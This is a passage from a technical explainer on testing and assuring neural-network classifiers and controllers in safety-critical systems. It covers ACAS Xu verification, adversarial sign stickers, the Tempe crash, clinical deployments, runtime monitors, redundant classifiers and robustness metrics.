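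4. Repeat from step 2. If no points are left, the collision cannot happen. If the two aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range, a possible encounter leads to the collision.
5. Replay that encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, use a finer grid and search again.

The search usually found a collision within a minute. In one example, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might solve this. In a more worrying example, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

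In a third example, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle describing its position jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

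Random simulation would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, in batches of 1.5 million, and each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, or about one in 21 million encounters. In the different-altitude collisions that random simulation found, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

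Bak and Tran also used the same method to prove that no collision was possible when the aircraft's own speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. The collisions, by contrast, occur with the original networks, but these belong to an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that a later version is unsafe.

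Other researchers have proved closed-loop safety for simpler relatives of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran describe a proof that took 227 hours of processor time for a horizontal system with two fixed speeds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks a vertical system against rules that earlier researchers had proved safe, instead of following the aircraft through time, so its guarantee has no time limit. For level flight, it proved that the networks used after a "do not climb" or "do not descend" command are safe, in about 20 minutes each. Designers can also keep a conventional lookup table as a fallback for the network, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes.

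### The state of closed-loop tools

The annual ARCH-COMP event compares tools that analyse neural networks in closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results, which cover four tools and 12 benchmarks. The systems include a cruise control, a quadrotor, a docking spacecraft and several pendulums. In each, the network receives the system's state, such as a distance and a speed, not camera images.

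The cruise control is the example most similar to the stop-sign car. Its network has five layers of 20 units. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tool has to prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. CORA proved this in 3.2 seconds, but only for a narrow range of starting conditions. For example, the car behind starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second.

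CORA's 23 results give an impression of what is possible. It proved 14 properties, disproved seven and left two open. (One of the 14 is for a pole balanced on a cart, where CORA managed the proof only after shrinking each range of starting values to 40% of its original size.)

One open question was whether the spacecraft keeps to its speed limit while docking. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's bounds grew until they were useless. This growth is hard to avoid in a closed loop. At each step, the tool calculates a region slightly larger than necessary, to make sure it contains every state the system could be in, and uses that region as the starting point for the next step. If the excess makes the region 10% wider each time, it is 45 times too wide after 40 steps.

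Training a network on whole sets of states instead of single states can make the proof much easier. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds with one trained on sets.

The benchmarks also include a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu, in which the pilot can choose how sharply to follow a command. CORA tested four initial rates of descent. The aircraft stayed clear of the intruder in two of the four cases when the pilot always chose the middle option, but in only one when the pilot always chose the worst permitted option. The networks were the same in both tests, so safety depended partly on how the pilot followed their commands.

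For now, engineers can prove properties of a closed loop if its network is small and receives only a few numbers, but they have to settle for estimating probabilities if the network is large and receives images. A car that brakes for stop signs needs a large network that receives images, so engineers have to rely on estimates that assume their data are representative.

### Stickers on real signs

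Tests on real products show that the system around a classifier can change the effect of an error. Most of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested keep a sign in memory once they detect it. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign but easier to use a fake one, because the car has to detect the fake only once.

Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection until it has passed the spot. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of hiding it on all ten occasions. A fake sign that the car mistakes for a real one 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being mistaken at least once. Memory therefore protects the car against missed signs but also preserves false detections.

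Most researchers had measured attacks by their average success over single frames. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results to allow for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the network.

The published success rates also poorly predicted which attack would work on a car. In the original papers, the three attacks had fooled unfamiliar networks 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% of the time. The 89.8% attack failed on every car, and the only two successes came from the other attacks. Each success is based on three runs, too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that attacks on commercial cars can work. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving conditions.

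### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. It was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was still roughly 110 metres away, and hard braking from that speed takes about 30 metres. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

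None of these labels should have been fatal, since a car has to avoid hitting vehicles and bicycles too. But each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, which it needed to predict where she was going. As a result, it did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then, the car did not brake immediately. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, because false alarms could make the car brake hard. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

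This software could have scored well for detection in a test of single frames, since it detected Herzberg in plenty of time. A confusion matrix would have shown that it mistook a pedestrian for a vehicle or a bicycle, but not that it erased its record of her path each time the label changed. To find the fault, a tester would have had to run the tracking and braking software on a sequence of frames in which the label changed.

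### Classifiers in clinics

Medical classifiers have a similar problem, although the system around them consists mostly of people. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of a Google classifier in 11 clinics in Thailand. The classifier checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, which can lead to blindness. In earlier tests, it had been about as accurate as specialists.

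The classifier sensibly rejects photographs that are too poor to grade, but in the clinics it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Many clinics had no darkened room for taking better ones. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong, and for some of them this meant a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. An accurate classifier does not help patients who give up on the referral, and the laboratory accuracy figures did not measure any of these problems.

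In medicine, randomised trials are also an established way to test the whole system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, radiologists read the mammograms with the help of AI, while in the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without it.

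Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, so detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include cancers that the screening missed, and they are often aggressive. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

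The trial measured what happened to the women, so its result reflects the software's mistakes that radiologists corrected and the correct warnings they ignored. It did not establish whether fewer women died. The result applies to one combination of software, radiologists and screening rules, so a hospital that used the same software without radiologists could not rely on it.

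## Monitors and redundant classifiers

A system can be safer than its classifier if another part catches the classifier's mistakes. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks the classifier during operation and triggers a fallback when the classifier's output is unreliable. They can also run a second classifier and compare the outputs. In both cases, the benefit depends on how well the added part works on the inputs where the first classifier fails.

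### A score, a threshold and a fallback

A monitor scores how uncertain or unfamiliar each input is. If the score is above a threshold, the system ignores the classifier's answer and uses the fallback.

A common score is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The frame with scores of 4.1, 3.2 and 0.5 has probabilities of 70% for stop sign, 28% for speed limit and 2% for no sign, so its entropy is 0.68, out of a maximum of 1.10. A clear frame with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would accept the clear frame and reject the doubtful one.

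Other monitors flag images unlike the training data, using an atypicality score like the one for choosing which images to label. This is one form of out-of-distribution detection.

The fallback has to suit the system. The National Academies committee suggests that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. In the Thai eye clinics, the fallback for a poor photograph was a trip to a specialist, which was safe but a burden on the patient.

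Suppose a classifier gets 1% of frames wrong, and its monitor catches 90% of the errors but raises false alarms on 5% of the correct answers. Out of 10,000 frames:

| | Accepted | Sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9,405 | 495 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 90 |

The rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the monitor raises an alarm on 5.85% of frames, and only 90 of every 585 alarms correspond to actual errors. At 30 frames a second, this is nearly two alarms a second. A car can't brake for each of them, so it would have to wait for several alarms close together before braking, which uses up stopping distance. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors, so developers need a better score to reduce both.

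Attacks make the trade-off much worse, because they can produce wrong answers that look confident. Sournac and colleagues measured what share of attacked CIFAR-10 images a system could accept while keeping errors to 5% of the accepted answers. One of their adversarially trained networks classified 55% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, so a perfect uncertainty score would have let the system accept 58% of them. With the network's own score, it could accept only 23%. For two other networks, the figures were 26% and 18%.

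### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set the threshold. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. One simple version works as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled frames that the network did not train on.
2. For each frame, record the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.
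3. Sort these probabilities and take the tenth lowest. Suppose it is 20%.
4. For each new frame, output every class with a probability of at least 20%.

The clear frame gets the set {stop sign}, and the doubtful one gets {stop sign, speed limit}. A car programmed to be cautious would slow down whenever the set includes "stop sign".

The guarantee assumes that the new frame comes from the same source as the other 999. The probability that the classifier assigns to the frame's correct class is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set leaves out the correct class only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which has a 1% chance. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces large sets that are of little use.

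However, the 99% is an average over all frames. Suppose 2% of the calibration frames show snow, and the sets leave out the correct class in 20% of the snowy frames and 0.6% of the others. The average is about 1%, which meets the guarantee, but the rate throughout a snowstorm is 20%. If the car moves to a region where 20% of frames show snow, the average rises to about 4.5%. The argument about ranks fails there because the new frames don't come from the same source as the calibration frames, and the program's output doesn't show that this has happened.

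The National Academies committee wants developers to calibrate a model's uncertainty estimates to the conditions after deployment. This takes little data, and a car can do it while driving if the right answers become available. For example, a car that predicts another vehicle's path can check the prediction a few seconds later. But a car that fails to detect a stop sign may never receive the right answer. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls this lack of ground truth the main limit on runtime monitoring.

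### Detectors also make mistakes

The National Academies committee recommends a novelty detector for every learned component, plus a detector that reports when the system leaves its operational domain. A car designed only for motorways in daylight and good weather could use GPS to check the road, but it would need a camera to check for fog. If the fog detector is a learned component, it will make errors too, and the car may keep driving in fog.

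Novelty detectors can also fail because networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If colour is enough to separate stop signs from the other two classes, a network may learn little about shape or lettering. A red "wrong way" sign could then have almost the same internal representation as a stop sign, and the detector would not flag it as new.

Testing such a detector is also difficult. Once developers have collected examples of something new, they usually want to train on them, and then the examples are no longer new. They can hold some back for testing, but the result is valid only if these examples represent the new inputs that will arise in operation. As the National Academies committee points out, nobody can check this before deployment. Detectors that flag conditions outside the operational domain are easier to test, because an independent team can collect examples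 of those conditions.

A monitor that misses a tenth of the errors is still useful because it catches the rest. But the 90% catch rate was measured on errors that testers already knew about. A monitor that relies on the classifier's internal representation may also miss errors caused by that representation.

### Two classifiers instead of one

If two classifiers each miss 1% of stop signs and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.01% of signs. But some of the errors may have a shared cause, such as a low sun or a gap in the training data. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If a tenth of each classifier's misses have a shared cause, both classifiers miss those 0.1% of signs. Their other misses coincide by chance on about 0.008% of signs. The total is about 0.11%, about eleven times as high as with independent errors.

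Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, use a general formula. If each classifier fails with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²

With *p* = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the joint failure rate is again 0.11%. If developers reduce *p* to 0.1% but the correlation stays the same, the joint failure rate falls only about tenfold, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if the classifiers were independent.

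The second classifier also adds false alarms. If the car brakes when either classifier reports a stop sign, and each wrongly reports one in 1% of frames with no stop sign, the car could brake unnecessarily in nearly 2% of those frames.

Redundancy is attractive partly because it could make very low failure rates testable, but only if the redundant systems fail almost independently. Under their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly testing whether a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. With two independent systems, testers could check each one against a much looser limit, using only 52 million frames. A correlation of just 0.01 between the systems' errors raises this to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

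### How often different networks fail together

In conventional software, running two different versions typically makes failures ten to a hundred times rarer, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). Networks have shown much less benefit. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10 photographs. In some pairs, the two networks had the same training data, design and method of choosing starting values, and in others all three differed. The last two columns follow from their error rates and correlations:

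| Images | Pair | Error rate of each | Correlation | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 7.7% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 11% | 26% |

Making the networks different lowered the correlation between their failures but did not reduce joint failures, because the individual networks became less accurate. Almost all of this drop came from using different training data, while changing the design had hardly any effect. In another experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to treat the failures as independent. The result suggests that a second kind of sensor may be more useful than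 a second network on the same camera.

The correlation was also higher for more confident answers. For the CIFAR-10 pairs that differed in all three ways, it was 0.23 in the least confident eighth of the photographs, but at least 0.80 in each of the three most confident eighths. A confidence monitor and a comparison of two networks may therefore miss many of the same errors.

Larger networks also share errors. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five networks on the same collection of skin photographs. The number of images that all five misclassified was far higher than chance would produce. The researchers then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct labels, measured by Cohen's kappa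 (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the easier images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Poor image quality explains some of these errors. If a hospital sends doubtful cases to a doctor, the doctor may fail on the same images as the classifier.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten network designs on images that record many wavelengths of light. Seven or more networks misclassified 30% of the pixels that at least one network misclassified. The overlap in errors between two networks averaged 0.47 across all pairs and 0.54 among the four best networks. In one run, all ten networks misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, mostly by confusing similar-looking classes.

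A second classifier may not help even when the measured overlap in errors is low. Researchers often measure this overlap with error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each classifier is right or wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency can't be high if the classifiers' accuracies are very different. Suppose one classifier fails on 5% of images and another on 1%, and the better one fails only where the worse one does. The worse classifier then adds no protection, yet error consistency is only 0.32. Engineers should look directly at the joint failure rate, which is how often both classifiers fail on the same image.

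### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, used two networks to argue for a higher safety rating. Their system reads airport signs through a camera on a taxiing aircraft. It is meant to warn the pilots, or brake, if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. The networks differ in several ways, and different people developed them:

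| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, one stage, 19-layer core | Faster R-CNN, two stages, 50-layer core |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

A monitor compares the two networks' outputs. If both networks report the same type of sign and draw similar enough boxes around it, the monitor passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The monitor divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and the result must be at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can meet this limit even if one is half a width to the side of the other. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, not to achieve a particular error rate.

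In aviation, design assurance levels set how rigorously developers must work, with A the strictest. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that two different networks, each developed to level D, meet level C when combined with the monitor. They analysed 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the networks instead of the final code. For the remaining five, which include tracing requirements and measuring test coverage, they relied on the two-network design as the justification.

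The claim therefore depends on the networks failing on different images, but the paper does not report how often they fail together. Using two simulators protects against a fault in either one, but both data sets cover the same three airports, distances of 10 to 16 metres and four times of day, none of them at night. Both networks could misread a sign in the same way in the dark, and the monitor would pass on the error. If both miss the sign, the monitor has nothing to compare. Even when the monitor works, it only removes a doubtful answer, so the pilots still have to notice the sign themselves.

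### Falling back on a lookup table

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, had an advantage that image classifiers lack. The correct command for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is already in a set of lookup tables. The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, too much for typical aircraft computers, which is why engineers wanted to compress them into neural networks. But the networks sometimes give a different command from the tables. The hybrid system keeps the parts of the tables where this can happen:

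1. Divide the possible encounters into boxes, using the grid values in the tables as boundaries.
2. For each box, try to prove that every command the network can give there is one that the tables allow.
3. If the proof fails, store the table entries for that box in a "safety net".
4. In flight, check whether the current encounter is in a stored box. If it is, use the table entry. Otherwise, use the network.

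The researchers did this for aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast verifier took about 15 minutes per set of networks, and exact verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. The two chosen sets of networks agreed with the tables 95.4% and 95.8% of the time, and their safety nets took less than a megabyte.

The verifier has already found every box where the network might be wrong, so this monitor does not have to estimate where the errors are, as one based on uncertainty does. The proof covers every point in a box, not just its corners. However, it shows only that the system follows the tables, so any mistakes in the tables remain. Allowing for all speeds would take about 37 billion boxes, roughly 121,000 times as many.

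*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes an open version for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. Its developers ran the networks on every grid point and stored a correction for each wrong answer in a table. The networks were right at 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The complete systems took up 4.8 and 223 megabytes, and corrections made up nearly all of the vertical system. A less accurate network would need a larger table, but the system would be no less safe. The guarantee covers only the grid points, so it is weaker than that of Damour and colleagues. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point.

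The network may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the tables as a graph of yes-or-no decisions that reproduces every entry exactly and fits on embedded computers.

None of these designs can work for a camera-based classifier, because nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible image. The closest equivalent for the stop-sign car is a map of known stop signs. The car could use the map to brake for a permanent sign that the classifier misses, but the map would not show a folding sign that a road crew put out that morning.

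## Combining the three kinds of robustness test

Testing a classifier with attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar data gives a safety engineer three scores. A single test would be enough if its score predicted the other two. Otherwise, the engineer has to combine all three scores and needs to know whether training that improves one makes another worse.

### Whether one score predicts another

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. These included 38 corruptions, attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), and seven natural shifts, which are sets of unmodified photographs that differ from ImageNet's. One of the seven was ImageNet-V2, the re-collected test set.

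Accurate networks tend to do better under every condition, so the scores would rise and fall together even if robustness did not carry over from one condition to another. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how much better a network does than its ordinary accuracy predicts. They call this effective robustness:

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is the network's accuracy on familiar images and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary networks reach at the same acc₁. Suppose ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on familiar images have 68% accuracy on shifted ones. A network that also has 80% accuracy on familiar images but 75% on shifted ones then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 percentage points.

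Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. ImageNet-V2 is a mild shift on which nearly all networks perform as their accuracy predicts, so there is little variation in effective robustness for other measures to correlate with. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions. Yet networks trained on those corruptions had no substantial advantage on new sets of photographs.

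Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while another network trained on 300 million images did not improve. These comparisons are also less certain than the others because the networks were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the measure uses only ImageNet to represent familiar images, but ImageNet may not be equally similar to each network's training data.

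*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found a similar result. Networks with more errors on corrupted or attacked images also had more errors on shifted data, but these scores added no significant information to the ordinary error rate. Errors on other shifted data sets were a better predictor than any of these measures. This suggests that a carmaker planning to sell in a new country would learn more from photographs taken in another foreign country than from adding noise to the photographs it already has.

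Corruption tests are more informative about individual photographs. Wei and colleagues used them to predict which photographs were most likely to fail when someone rephotographed them from a screen or a print. The predictions got worse when they gave each photograph the score of another in the same class, so the scores must reflect the particular photograph and not only its class. A corruption test can help a tester decide what to test next, even though it is little help in predicting how a network will rank on new data.

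### What adversarial training does to the other scores

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied how it affects performance under other conditions. They tested 20 adversarially trained networks, covering two designs, two kinds of perturbation limit and five attack strengths. One of their test sets was ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with new backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

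Their results and those of two other studies point in different directions:

| Change in the images | Study | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions of ImageNet | Moayeri and colleagues | Falls in proportion to clean accuracy |
| Household objects at home (ObjectNet) | Moayeri and colleagues | Falls more than in proportion |
| Worst of 20 neighbouring video frames | Taori and colleagues | Falls by 8.5 points on one set and 0.7 on another |
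| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | Taori and colleagues | Rises by 5.7 points for one network |
| Corruptions of tissue images | Mouton and colleagues | Rises from 24.89% to 45.78% |
| Corruptions of retina scans | Mouton and colleagues | Rises from 27.72% to 60.90% |

On the video frames, the adversarially trained networks did 6.7 and 4.9 points better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower than that of comparable, ordinarily trained networks that they still got fewer frames right on average.

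The two results on corruptions conflict. One possible reason is that the ordinary medical networks performed very badly on corrupted images, which left adversarial training a lot of room to help. The network for tissue images fell from 88.55% to 24.89%. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training on corrupted images might shrink the advantage of adversarial training, and one of their five data sets, of chest X-rays, showed no advantage. They did not test images from other hospitals, so a hospital can't conclude from their results that an adversarially trained classifier would perform better with another laboratory's stain.

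### Why resisting attacks can encourage shortcuts

Moayeri and colleagues explain the ObjectNet result with a simple linear model. The same reasoning works for a network that scores a frame with a weighted sum of two features, an octagon and a junction. In the training data, both features equal 1 if there is a stop sign and −1 if there isn't. The network can give the octagon a weight of 1 and the junction a weight of 0, or give each a weight of one half. Either way, every stop sign in the training data scores 1.

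Suppose an attacker can change the features by ε, measured with the ℓ₂ norm. If all the weight is on the octagon, the attacker can lower the score by ε. If the weight is split equally, the attacker has to spread the change over both features and can lower the score by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) · ε ≈ 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favours the split. But a folding stop sign on an open road has an octagon and no junction, so its features are 1 and −1. The network with split weights, though harder to attack, gives it a score of zero, which doesn't indicate whether the sign is there.

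With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full ε at once, so splitting the weight doesn't help. Relying on the junction pays off only if that feature varies more than the octagon. If it takes the values 3 and −3, a weight of one third is enough for a score of 1, and the attacker can then lower the score by only ε/3. (In general, an attack with an ℓₚ limit can lower the score by ε times the ℓ_q norm of the weights, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1.)

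Tests on real networks fit this account fairly well. In one test, Moayeri and colleagues used pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken from either the same class or a random one. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ₂ attacks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, compared with five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. One ResNet-50 trained against ℓ₂ attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

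A shortcut can also improve a classifier's result in an attack test. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most images in five of the CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most images in the other five slightly green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A stop-sign classifier that relies on junctions could benefit in the same way, so testers should also run attacks on photographs from unfamiliar roads.

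Adversarial training sometimes weakens shortcuts instead of strengthening them. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, trained one classifier, used it to alter the training data, and then trained a second classifier on the altered data. When the shortcut matched the class only moderately often, ℓ∞ alterations made the second classifier rely on it less. They also helped when the match was very close, if the true feature was easy to separate into classes. These results come from linear classifiers and artificial data. A carmaker couldn't use them to predict the effect on its own network without first knowing which shortcuts its training data contain.

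### Attacks on unfamiliar images

Testers can attack images that are already unfamiliar instead of comparing separate scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 706 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *OODRobustBench*, which includes 23 shifts in the data and six types of attack that the networks had not been trained against.

In *OODRobustBench*, robustness to attack dropped considerably on shifted images, but networks that were more robust on familiar images were also more robust on shifted ones, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear. This does not contradict Taori and colleagues, who compared robustness to attack with ordinary accuracy on new photographs, rather than with robustness to attack on shifted images. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that extra data, more varied training images, better network designs and some training penalties can improve robustness under shift.

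The results so far do not justify dropping any of the three tests. Researchers have proposed several mathematical ways to combine them.

### Distributionally robust risk

Distributionally robust risk is the highest average loss over all data distributions that are close to the original one. If *Q*₀ is the distribution of the data, *D* measures the distance between two distributions, and ε is the permitted distance, the risk is

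*R*(ε) = max{ average loss under *Q* : *D*(*Q*, *Q*₀) ≤ ε }

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, *R* is the highest error rate the classifier could have on any nearby distribution. *R* depends heavily on *D*. Suppose a classifier gets 100 photographs right. A change of size 4 is enough to make it get ten of them wrong, while the other 90 need a change of size 20.

- A limit on every image: if no photograph can change by more than 8, the worst distribution contains wrong answers for the ten fragile ones, and the risk is 10%.
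- A limit on the average: if photographs can change by 8 on average, the total budget is 800. The ten fragile photographs use up 40, and the remaining 760 is enough for 38 others. The risk is 48%.
- A limit on frequencies: if photographs can become more or less common but can't change, the risk is zero, because the classifier gets every unaltered photograph right.

The first choice gives adversarial risk, the error rate under a perfect attack. Each photograph has its own limit, so changing one leaves the same room for changing the others. The worst distribution therefore contains the worst permitted version of every photograph:

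*R* = average over (*x*, *y*) of max{ loss(*x*′, *y*) : *x*′ in *P*(*x*) }

This choice of *D* is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The second choice, the 1-Wasserstein distance, lets an attacker concentrate on changing a few images a lot. The third covers changes in the operational profile, such as a snowier winter. A common variant divides the data into groups, such as types of weather, and uses the highest error rate of any group.

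One formula can therefore express both attacks and changes in frequency, but corruptions fit less well. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows versions of a rose hip photograph with noise, motion blur or altered colours. Each version changes at least one pixel value by 240/255, thirty times the usual limit for attacks, and still shows a rose hip. A different change of the same size turns the photograph into a picture of something else. A limit large enough to include the corruptions would also require the classifier to label that other picture a rose hip.

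The National Academies committee adds that a single model built to be robust to every nearby distribution may be too conservative to perform well. It regards distributionally robust learning as related to what safety-critical systems need, but wants further work to connect it to risk.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) combines distributional robustness with formal verification. The method assumes only the mean and covariance of the inputs, and covers every distribution that shares them. It tries to prove that the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%, meets the safety requirement.

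A simpler calculation on the margin shows how cautious this is. If the margin is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, it is negative in 0.13% of cases. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, it could be negative in up to 10% of cases. The method also uses a matrix with a row and a column for every input and unit in the network. For a million units, the matrix would have a trillion entries, so for now the method suits small controllers better than image classifiers.

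### Between the average and the worst case

An average over random changes can hide an image on which the classifier often fails, while a worst-case test gives the same result for an image that fails on 40% of changes and one that fails on almost none. Take three images, with random changes drawn from the permitted set:

| | Wrong on random changes | Above a 5% tolerance | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
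| First image | 0% | No | Yes |
| Second image | 1% | No | Yes |
| Third image | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 13.7% on average | One third | 100% |

The middle column is based on *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022). (George Pappas, who led the National Academies committee, is a co-author.) The tester chooses a tolerance and, for each image, ignores that share of the changes, starting with the worst, then takes the highest loss among the rest. With a tolerance of 5%, only the third image counts as a failure. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the worst case.

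Rice, Bair and colleagues had proposed a different measure in *Robustness between the Worst and Average Case* (2021). It raises the loss for each change to a power *r*, averages the results and takes the *r*-th root:

(average of *L*ʳ)^(1/*r*)

With *r* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *r* grows, the largest losses dominate. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, an image with error rate *p* contributes *p*^(1/*r*) to the average over images. The average over the three images rises from 13.7% at *r* = 1 to 24% at *r* = 2 and 51% at *r* = 10.

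For weather or camera noise, the 5% tolerance is more useful than either extreme. The attack found a harmful change to the first image, but random changes almost never produce it. For a deliberate attack, all three images are equally vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one harmful change per image. An intermediate measure therefore can't replace an attack test, no matter how the tester sets *r* or the tolerance.

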